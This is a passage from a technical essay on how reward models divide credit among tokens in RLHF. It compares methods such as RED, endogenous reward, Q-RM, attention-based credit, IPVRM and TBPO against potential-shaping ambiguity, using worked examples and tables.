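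Only in the last case do the credits have a clear meaning. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that scoring incomplete text requires care, and says that the score of a partial text could ideally be its expected reward when the current model fills in the rest. Standard reward models are not trained to score prefixes this way, and Rashid and colleagues proved that training on complete responses allows any scores for prefixes. A developer can check a given reward model by sampling continuations of a prefix from a stated policy, scoring the completed responses, and comparing their average score with the score of the prefix. If the two agree, *RED* can calculate differences in expected reward with little compute.

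The training results can't replace this check. On the question-answering dataset Nectar, reinforcement learning with the *RED* credits raised a LLaMA model's average reward to 3.48, compared with 1.46 when the reward was placed on the last token. The researchers then added random noise to every token's credit and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token to keep the totals the same. Even when the noise was as large as the spread of the credits, training with the noisy credits still did better than training with the last-token reward.

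This comes close to the experiment that Se-DPO's training gains left open, which is to set the credits arbitrarily and train again. The *RED* paper takes the result as evidence that a non-optimal redistribution can still work well. A better-trained model is therefore weak evidence that "Yes" deserved exactly the credit it got.

### Credits from logits

Some methods take the anchor from the network itself. A language model's logits determine its probabilities only up to a constant at each prefix, and the "endogenous reward" treats those constants as meaningful. With the temperature set to 1, it gives a token

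$$r(s,a) = \ell(s,a) - \log \sum_{a'} e^{\ell(sa,\,a')}$$

where $\ell$ is the logit and the second term is the soft value of the next prefix.

A model that writes A two thirds of the time, and then G three quarters of the time, might have logits of 0.69 for A and 0 for B, followed by 1.10 for G and 0 for E after A. The soft value after A is then 1.39, so A gets a credit of −0.69, G gets 1.10 and E gets 0. If both logits after A were lower by 1, the model would write each text with the same probability as before, but A would get 0.31, G 0.10 and E −1.

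*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists two assumptions behind the 2025 result that introduced this reward. The training text must consist of nearly optimal demonstrations, and writing must be a deterministic process in which each token is appended to the text. Both assumptions help to connect the model's probabilities with a reward, but neither fixes the constants, and the derivation in *LC-ERD* doesn't fix them either. The unstated assumption that training leaves the right constants is what identifies the reward.

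A developer could make the token credits correct by definition, for instance by training the network until the soft value is zero at every prefix. The endogenous reward would then equal the log probability of the token, which is −0.41 for A, −0.29 for G after A and −1.39 for E. This convention is well defined, but no token can receive more than zero, so long responses tend to lose to short ones. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a "triviality bias" in rewards based on a model's confidence. The most predictable token always scores best, so text in which every next word is obvious gets nearly the maximum reward.

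*Beyond Imitation* states that demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping, yet one of its theorems bounds the distance between a learned reward and a single correct one. The theorem assumes a penalty on rewards that is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. The proof sets the slope of the penalty to zero at the correct reward, so the correct reward is the one at that lowest point, and the penalty alone determines it. If the penalty were the sum of squared rewards, for example, the correct reward would be zero for every token, whatever the demonstrations contained.

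### A separate model for token scores

Chen and colleagues, whose heatmap showed DPO crediting line breaks, built an alternative called Q-RM. This separate network gives every token a raw score $Z(s,a)$ and does not have to generate text. They start with the log probabilities from a softmax over these scores, average them over each response and fit the averages to preferences. This initial version allows only one division of credit, for the same reason that DPO does.

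Calculating the softmax at every token takes a lot of compute, so Q-RM simplifies it by assuming that the ideal model is almost certain of every next token. The log of the softmax's denominator is then close to the highest score at that prefix. With this step alone, Q-RM would still have an anchor, because the best next token would always get zero. In our example, A and G would get 0, B would get −0.69 and E would get −1.10, as they do with the DPO log ratios when β is close to zero.

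Then they replace the terms that contain the highest scores with the same constant, usually 2, for every pair. The loss now depends only on the average raw score of each response, so the credit can again be divided differently without changing the loss, which the softmax had prevented. Columns (i) and (ii) have the same averages, but if we read them as Q-RM scores, a softmax gives A a probability of two thirds in column (i) and one half in column (ii).

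Chen and colleagues also prove that a score's deviation from the average score at its prefix equals the true Q-value's deviation from its own average there. The proof holds for the ideal policy's scores, but training with the simplified loss isn't guaranteed to find them, because many other scores give the same loss. The division of credit Q-RM learns comes from its starting weights and from how the network generalizes across prefixes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that good token scores depend on a strong starting model. Q-RM works well in practice, matching an ordinary reward model's accuracy on GSM8K with about a twelfth of the training samples, but the theory doesn't explain why the particular scores it learns should be the right ones.

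### Restricting what a reward can depend on

Ruling out some token rewards in advance is another way to get a unique answer. For example, if a token's reward can't depend on the tokens before it, only column (i) is left, up to a constant at each position.

Unlike the other anchors, this restriction can conflict with labellers' choices, because it requires that replacing E with G raise the total by the same amount after A as after B. The requirement holds exactly in our example, but that doesn't prove the restriction is true, because column (ii) predicts the same choices.

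*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies conflicts of this kind for rewards of whole responses. In its example, labellers compare three responses and prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability two thirds. A reward model whose internal representation can't distinguish the first response from the third has to predict an even split between them. A richer representation can distinguish all three, but then no reward fits the preferences, because they are cyclic.

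In their experiments with real and synthetic preferences, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail. We therefore can't use a good fit to choose a restriction for token credit. A coarse class can identify the credits by omitting distinctions that labellers care about, while a class that can represent every prefix separately leaves all the potentials free.

### Credits that depend on later words

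All of the anchors above except equal spread give a token its credit as soon as it is written. Other methods assign credit only after the whole text, or at least the current step, is finished, based on which tokens mattered to the score. These hindsight attributions can be informative, but they are not token rewards in the sense of this theory, and the theorems about potential shaping don't apply to them.

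Chan and colleagues proposed the best-known example, Attention Based Credit, or ABC. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the network's internal representation at a given position. ABC takes the weights from the reward model's last layer at the position where the model scores the finished response. It averages them over the layer's attention heads, rescales them to add up to 1 over the response, and gives each token the resulting share of the score.

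Chan and colleagues claim that this is equivalent to potential shaping, and the claim also appears in the conference abstract of *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their potential for a prefix is the final score multiplied by the total attention on the tokens so far. Suppose the reward model puts 90% of its attention on A when it scores AG, and 50% when it scores AE. A then gets 1.61 in AG and 0.35 in AE. The potential after A would have to equal both numbers, but a function of the prefix can have only one value there.

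The proof avoids this problem by using the score of the response the language model would write from the prefix if it always chose the most likely token. This makes the final score a function of the prefix. But when the model picks any other token, the predicted ending changes, and so do the final score and the attention on all the earlier tokens. The change in potential then no longer equals the credit that ABC assigns.

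The weaker claim that the best model stays the best does hold, because the credits of each response still add up to its score, so every language model has the same average total as before. (The formula in the proof adds the attention credits on top of the last-token reward, which doubles the total, but the experiments keep the total constant.) But reinforcement learning methods usually evaluate a token by the rewards from that token onward. Potential shaping preserves the gap of 1.10 in remaining reward between G and E after A. With the attention weights above, the remaining reward is 0.18 for G and 0.35 for E, so the algorithm would push the model towards E, although labellers prefer AG to AE three times out of four.

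Real attention weights may rarely be this misleading. Equal spread has the same flaw, but in this example it keeps the order and halves the gap to 0.55. The noise in the *RED* experiment is less harmful because it averages zero whatever the model writes next, so it adds variance to the learning signal without biasing it.

The experiments with ABC are mixed. The table gives the average reward during training in the three tasks that Chan and colleagues tried.

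| Task | ABC | Last token | Equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

In dialogue, spreading the credit equally over the tokens achieved most of the improvement without any information about which tokens mattered. *RED* tested ABC on Nectar and reports an average reward of −0.43, well below the 1.46 with the last-token reward.

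Attention weights are also never negative, so every token in a response gets credit of the same sign, as Chan and colleagues point out. That sign depends on the level of the total rewards, which comparisons do not determine. If we subtract 1 from all the totals in our example, the credit of both tokens of AE changes from positive to negative.

Cao and colleagues criticize ABC for this and for treating attention as an explanation. Their own method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It adds the parts of a response in every possible order, with blanks in place of the parts not yet added, and averages how much each part raises the score. The Shapley value is the one division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, but only once we know the score of every incomplete combination.

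For AG, the credit of A is the average of the score of "A, blank" and the drop in score from 1.79 when a blank replaces A. If the reward model scores "A, blank" at 0.69 and "blank, G" at 1.10, A gets 0.69. If it scores both at zero, A gets 0.90. Labellers' choices between finished responses determine neither score, so the fairness conditions do not narrow the possible credits for A.

The P2T method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also measures the effect of removing a token. It estimates how much a process reward model's score for a step would change if a padding token replaced one of the step's tokens. Testing every token separately would be slow, so P2T multiplies the gradient of the score by the difference between the two tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the network. This takes one forward and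 one backward pass for the whole step.

P2T divides the absolute value of each token's estimate by the sum of the absolute values in the step to get the token's weight $w_i$. If the step's score is $R_s$, the token gets $R_s(1 + 0.5\,w_i)$. The weights in a step sum to 1, so the tokens in a 100-token step together get 100.5 times its score. P2T therefore does not divide a fixed total. The estimates depend on later tokens in the same step, but not on later steps, because the process reward model reads from left to right. When Wu and colleagues used the signs of the estimates, so that a harmful word in a good step would lose credit, the results got worse.

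Adding P2T to a standard reinforcement learning method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8%. The baseline used only the correctness of the final answer, so this gain includes the benefit of having step scores at all.

*CreditFilter* uses hindsight in a milder form. Its theory concerns differences in mean value, but estimating these for every token would take too much computation. Instead, it gives each response one overall advantage and weights each token by how uncertain the model was when generating it, compared with the rest of the response. A token can lose weight because more uncertain tokens come later. The proof assumes that, given the prefix and the outcome, these later tokens provide no further information about the token's own effect. The weights can't be negative, so a sound step in a failed solution still gets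 some blame.

Many of these methods rescale their weights, as Se-DPO does to make them average 1 over a response. Rescaling keeps long responses or large raw scores from dominating, and it undoes a doubling of all the weights. It doesn't undo a shift of weight from one token to another, because the average is still 1. In a response of 50 tokens, fixing the average leaves 49 weights free to vary. Potential shaping can still change these, because it moves credit between tokens without changing the response's total reward, which is set by the comparisons.

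## What further data could determine token credit

Anchors divide credit among tokens by convention. To divide it based on evidence instead, researchers have to ask labellers about parts of a response and then interpret the answers.

### Comparing pieces of responses

Suppose labellers compare fragments, which are runs of consecutive tokens judged together with the prefix they follow. A fragment can be a single token or even empty. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.8 that, with logistic noise and unlimited data, such comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof assumes that labellers judge a fragment by the sum of the rewards inside it. An empty fragment then has a reward of zero, so the log odds of preferring a single token to nothing equal that token's reward:

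$$r(s,a) = \log \frac{P(a \succ \text{nothing})}{1 - P(a \succ \text{nothing})}$$

In the four-response example, column (i) gives A a reward of 0.69, so labellers would prefer A to nothing 67% of the time. Column (ii) gives A a reward of zero, so they would split evenly. Asking labellers about a single token can therefore distinguish these two sets of token rewards, which no comparison of whole responses can do.

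Shaping adds Φ(end) − Φ(start) to the reward of a fragment. This change is the same for all whole responses to one prompt, but it can differ between fragments because they can start and end anywhere. The empty fragment starts and ends at the same prefix, so its reward stays at zero under any shaping, and labellers can compare other fragments with it. In the small tree, comparing A, B, and G after A with the empty fragment would determine all three free numbers. A real tree would need about one extra judgement for every unfinished prefix, so a model would still have to generalize from judgements about a tiny sample of prefixes.

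It is strange to ask a labeller whether "Around" is better than nothing. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on very flexible comparisons, and they leave restricting the length of the fragments to future work. For text, we can determine most of the credit without empty fragments. If labellers compare unfinished openings with finished answers to the same prompt, any potential after the first token shows up in their choices. Only Φ(x) remains undetermined, and it adds the same amount to the credit of every possible first token.

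Comparing only fragments of equal length is riskier, because a constant added to every token reward would go undetected. A constant of 0.01 would give a response with 100 extra tokens one extra point. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found this problem in small grid worlds, where the constant can determine whether an agent tries to finish an episode or avoid finishing it. They reduced the effect by adding comparisons that include steps after the end of the episode, all with zero reward.

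The formula for $r(s,a)$ also relies on the exact pattern of labellers' mistakes. If labellers never made mistakes, their choices would determine less about the reward. Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues implies that error-free comparisons of fragments would still determine the sign of every step's reward and the order of the rewards, though not always their sizes. The signs would be enough to tell which tokens in a heatmap should be positive.

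### Which sources add something new

Every source of data leaves some changes to the reward undetected. If we combine two sources, a change stays undetected only when neither source reveals it. So if each source reveals some change that the other doesn't, the two together leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than either does alone (Skalse et al., Theorem 4.1).

A different kind of data may still not help. Skalse and colleagues warn that most data sources appear to have similar ambiguities, at least within one environment. Demonstrations, for example, leave the same potential undetermined as comparisons of whole responses do, so even a million of them would not settle whether A deserves 0.69 or zero.

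Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, but it's hard to see what a second environment would be for text, since appending a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix.

They also prove that anything we can calculate from a source has at least the same ambiguities as the source. For text, this gives a quick test of a proposed label. If we could calculate the label from the total rewards of whole responses and a rule for how responses continue, it can't detect potential shaping, however detailed it looks. Such a label may still be very useful when data are scarce.

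### Whether labellers judge only what is in the fragment

Theorem 3.8 assumes that labellers ignore everything outside the fragment. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge a fragment by its summed reward, which they call its partial return. In their example, every step has a reward of −1, so two paths of two steps have the same partial return, −2. One path is optimal, while the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than the best route would. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the optimal path.

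Their alternative is that people judge by regret, which is how much a fragment reduces the best total still achievable:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward inside} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the highest expected reward still to come. When steps have no random outcomes, the regret of a single step is the negative of its advantage under the best policy. The two models predict very different choices between fragments but identical choices between whole responses to the same prompt, so DPO's usual data can't show which model is right. The table shows how often four kinds of labeller would prefer a token to nothing in the four-response example. The last row uses β = 1 and a uniform reference model.

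| What the labeller judges by | A | B | G after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inside, column (i) | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| Reward inside, column (ii) | 50% | 50% | 86% |
| Regret | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Soft advantage | 57% | 40% | 60% |

The last two rows depend only on total rewards, so they would be the same whether column (i) or column (ii) held the labeller's true token rewards. These labellers' answers therefore don't reveal how the total reward is divided among tokens, even though the answers concern single tokens.

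Knox and colleagues describe how a researcher can mistake advantages for rewards. A researcher who assumes partial return and collects the answers in the regret row will conclude that A is worth 0, B is worth −0.69 and G after A is worth 0. These values are advantages, but the researcher can't detect the mistake from the data, because the advantages are themselves a possible token reward and predict every choice correctly. Assuming regret when the labeller judges by partial return is easier to detect. Regret is never negative, so a labeller who judges by it can't prefer any fragment to nothing more than half the time, and a 67% preference for A would rule out the regret model.

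The mistake does little harm in training. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies, and in their grid worlds it also made learning faster. The mistake is more serious when interpreting words. Suppose labellers in the museum example care only about the hour, but judge a fragment by how the reference model would probably finish it. With β = 1, they would prefer "At" to "Around" 58% of the time, and a researcher would wrongly record that they dislike "Around".

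Some evidence suggests that people judge by regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret described a dataset of human preferences better than partial return did. It also proved that the regret model can identify a reward in cases where partial return can't. But researchers had tested these methods only in simple grid worlds, where a viewer can see the goal and work out the best route. Someone reading half a paragraph usually can't know the best ending, and may instead notice that a figure is false.

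Knox and colleagues apply their argument to language models by treating a whole reply as one action in a longer conversation. They take no position on whether to divide the reply into token decisions, so their argument gives no direct support for reading a token's score as an advantage.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on the regret model. When the advantage includes an entropy bonus, it equals a constant times the logarithm of the optimal policy's probability. The method therefore replaces the advantages in the preference model with log probabilities and trains the policy directly on pairs of fragments. If labellers choose as the regret model assumes, training on unlimited data recovers the optimal policy. DPO is the special case in which each fragment is a single action and both fragments start from the same state.

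For a given β and reference model, unlimited comparisons of whole responses already determine the log ratios. Comparisons of fragments, judged by soft advantage, would then add nothing, but they could help a great deal when data is limited. Comparing AG with AE gives no information about the probability of A, because that probability cancels. If labellers instead compare A directly with B and choose A two times out of three, then with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the model has to write A two thirds of the time.

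Most of the experiments by Hejna and colleagues don't test how people choose. On six simulated robot tasks, a trained model generated the labels by estimating regret, so the assumption that labels reflect regret was true by construction. They also used 100 or 500 real human choices on each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. On three of these datasets, their method beat a baseline that first learns a reward, but on the fourth it lost by 48.3 to 71.6. They suspect that the person who labelled the fourth dataset followed a fixed set of rules instead of judging by regret. If so, the meaning of a label can change with the labeller's instructions.

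Knox and colleagues recommend studying how to influence people to follow a chosen preference model. For text, researchers could show two groups pairs of openings that differ mainly in their likely endings, asking one group to judge only the words shown and the other to judge how the text is likely to turn out. If both groups gave the same answers, the instructions would not have separated the reward for the words shown from the prospects for the rest of the text.

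### Training every prefix on the final outcome

Gao and colleagues extract more information from labels that developers already have. They argue that training on totals leaves local credit "weakly identified", so they train their implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM) directly on the parts.

One way to collect such data is to sample mathematical solutions from a language model and have a program check each final answer. The result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, is then attached to every prefix of the solution. A label of 1 means that this particular continuation succeeded, though the prefix may still contain a mistake from which the model recovered. If the model finished the same prefix many times, the average label would approach its chance of success from there. This is the mean value anchor again, with the sampling model as the continuation policy.

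The score of a prefix after $t$ tokens is the average log ratio so far:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}$$

Gao and colleagues divide by $t$ because the sum tends to grow with length. For each prefix of a successful solution, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\bar v_t - m)$, which pushes the score above a margin $m$. For each prefix of an unsuccessful solution, it is $-\log\big(1 - \sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)$, which pushes the score below $-m$. The loss for a solution is the average of its prefix losses.

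Gao and colleagues set the margin to 5, which separates good prefixes from bad ones but means the scores can no longer be read as probabilities. A prefix that leads to success 60% of the time would ideally have a score of 4.3, which the logistic function turns into 99%. They therefore describe the result as a score for telling prefixes apart rather than a calibrated probability.

To score a token, they return to the undivided sum and take the difference between two successive prefixes:

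$$t\,\bar v_t - (t-1)\,\bar v_{t-1} = \bar v_t + (t-1)\big(\bar v_t - \bar v_{t-1}\big)$$

The left-hand side is the token's log ratio times β, as in DPO, so IPVRM keeps DPO's formula but changes how the ratio is trained. The right-hand side shows a side effect of dividing by length. If the prefix score is 1 both before and after a token, the token's credit is 1 even though the score didn't change. A rise of 0.04 in the prefix score adds 4 to the credit of the 101st token but only 0.4 to that of the 11th. Log ratios also can't match this target exactly, because they can't be positive for every possible next token. Gao and colleagues caution that the difference is neither a change in probability nor an unbiased estimate of the future return.

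Two tests compared IPVRM with log ratios from DPO and with the implicit process reward model of Yuan and colleagues, which fits the sum of the log ratios to whether each answer is right or wrong. In best-of-N, the reward model chooses one solution from 4, 16 or 64, and the score is how often that choice is correct. ProcessBench measures how well the model locates the wrong step in a solution, as an F1 score out of 100.

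| Base model | Test | DPO | Implicit process reward | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Best-of-N | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | ProcessBench | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Best-of-N | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | ProcessBench | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Best-of-N | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ProcessBench | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

With Qwen3-8B, the three methods are almost equally good at choosing solutions, but IPVRM is more than three points better at finding errors. We would expect this pattern if training on whole solutions determines the totals well but the parts poorly. With Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM has a much larger lead in finding errors, at 11.3 points over DPO, but it also chooses better solutions, so better totals may explain some of that lead.

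A change of text format could produce the same pattern. The reward models were trained on solutions with labelled actions such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY", and best-of-N used solutions from the same source. ProcessBench uses solutions in a different format. The DPO model may have learned the right credit for its training format but failed to transfer it to the ProcessBench format. Testing the model on solutions in the original format with planted errors would distinguish between the two explanations.

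The methods differ in more than the prefix labels. IPVRM used β = 10 and the other two used 0.05, although IPVRM's division by length makes these equivalent for the total of a 200-token solution. IPVRM's margin accounts for little of its gain in finding errors, since removing the margin lowered its ProcessBench score with Qwen3-0.6B only from 39.1 to 37.0. Its best-of-N score fell to 26.1, slightly below DPO's.

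A better-controlled result comes from changing which prefixes count most in IPVRM's own loss. The format, β and margin stayed the same. With Qwen3-0.6B, the scores were:

| Prefixes with most weight | Best-of-N, MATH-500 only | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 46.5 | 37.2 |
| All equal | 45.2 | 39.1 |
| Early | 43.1 | 40.1 |

Putting more weight on early prefixes made the model better at finding errors and worse at choosing solutions. This is fairly good evidence that supervising parts of a response affects error-finding separately from ranking. But a model can also learn to find errors without prefix labels. Q-RM, the separate scoring network of Chen and colleagues, learns from whole responses with a loss that doesn't determine token credit, and it scored 45.3 on ProcessBench with Qwen3-8B, almost the same as IPVRM.

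Scoring single tokens is a much harder test than scoring steps. Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, took the five most probable next tokens and let the language model finish the solution once from each. Over 2,500 such branches, the correlation between IPVRM's score for a token and success was 0.02, which is about what chance alone could produce. The correlation is low partly because a single attempt is a noisy measure of a token's effect. If tokens typically change the chance of success by 5 percentage points, even perfect scores would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with success. Finishing each branch many times would be a fairer test, but so far this experiment has given no evidence that IPVRM scores individual tokens correctly.

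Even perfect IPVRM values would be specific to one continuation policy, so Gao and colleagues keep retraining the reward model on new solutions as the language model improves. We also can't detect potential shaping from prefix outcomes, because we could calculate the chance of success from the outcomes of whole solutions and the policy that writes them. IPVRM defines what prefix scores mean and gives the model many more examples to learn them from.

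### Labels for individual steps

The information in step labels depends on what they measure. Yuan and colleagues note that some earlier work defines a step's reward as its correctness, and other work as how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. An annotator who marks "7 × 8 = 54" as wrong supplies information that final answers don't contain, because a solution can recover from the slip. Math-Shepherd's labels, by contrast, come from sampled completions. With enough samples, they follow from the outcomes of whole solutions, so they don't remove the ambiguity due to the potential either.

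Neither kind of label reaches single tokens, because a step's total leaves the division among its tokens open, just as a response's total does.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether Math-Shepherd's labels would improve their DPO-trained reward model. They added a second stage of training that was meant to raise the implicit reward of steps with positive labels and lower that of steps with negative ones. The resulting model chose a correct solution 50.1% of the time, compared with 50.4% before, averaged over three language models and three numbers of candidates. (The averages printed in the paper are 49.2% and 49.3%, but the individual results give the higher figures.)

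Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because their labels were noisy and a better algorithm might have used them well. Their test is another reason for caution, since best-of-N records only whether the chosen solution has the right answer. They ranked solutions by their lowest step reward, but two models could give that reward to different steps and still choose the same solution. In the Qwen3-8B results, reward models that tied on best-of-N differed by three points on ProcessBench, so a tie on best-of-N doesn't rule out better step credit.

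These labels also contained little new information, because the reward model had already learned from the outcomes of whole solutions, and Math-Shepherd's labels are estimates based on more such outcomes. A better experiment would use human labels of correctness and test how well the reward model locates errors.

### Token preferences that nobody stated

In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to learn token preferences from the usual comparisons of whole responses. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), pairs the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses by position. It assumes a Bradley-Terry choice between the two tokens in each pair, given the different prefixes they follow. A token's score is the expected reward if the reference model finishes the response in one version of the method, and the advantage in the other. They prove that,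 if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, a sufficiently flexible model recovers the best policy for a token-level objective.

No labeller made those token choices. Suppose someone in the museum example prefers "Around five" to "At six" because of the hour. TBPO counts the pair as a win for "Around" over "At". Labellers would choose "Around five" 73% of the time, so "Around" would win 73% of these comparisons. But under TBPO's model, "Around" should win only 40% of them, since the reference model is more likely to get the hour right after "At".

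Averaging over many pairs shrinks the mismatch. If the reference model writes both responses, answers that begin with "At" beat answers that begin with "Around" 59% of the time, and TBPO's model predicts 60%. The labels then work roughly like IPVRM's, as noisy evidence about prospects. But published preference datasets often contain responses from other models, and then the average may not match TBPO's prediction.

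TBPO also defines the preference between two longer texts as the product of the token preferences, which doesn't match ordinary comparisons. AG and AE share their first token, which contributes a factor of 0.5, and the choice between G and E contributes 0.75. The product is 0.375, but labellers prefer AG 75% of the time. The opposite preference would have a probability of 0.125, so the two probabilities add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

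Nguyen and colleagues reasonably call their method a "surrogate" derived from preferences between whole responses. Llama 3 8B averaged 70.5 over six general benchmarks when trained with this method, compared with 66.2 when trained with DPO. Because those benchmarks test the model's answers, the token preferences remain an assumption.

The last table sets out what each source could identify with unlimited data, and what we would have to assume.

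| Data source | Quantity identified | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of whole responses | Differences in total reward, and soft advantages for a chosen β and reference model | Choices depend on total reward through a known curve |
| Comparisons of fragments, including single tokens and empty ones, judged by content | The reward of each token | Labellers ignore what might follow, and their errors are logistic |
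| The same comparisons, judged by regret or prospects | The advantage of each token | Labellers share a known standard for how the text should or would continue |
| Final outcomes attached to every prefix, as in IPVRM | The chance of success from each prefix, if the margin is zero and the model can represent it | A known policy writes the continuations |
| Step labels from sampled completions, as in Math-Shepherd | The prospects after each step | A known policy writes the completions |
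| Human labels of step correctness | Whether each step is correct, but not the credit of its tokens | Annotators agree on what a step is and what makes it correct |
| Comparisons of whole responses, read as token choices, as in TBPO | Token preferences, but only within the assumed model | Each token choice follows the assumed model, and response labels can stand in for it |
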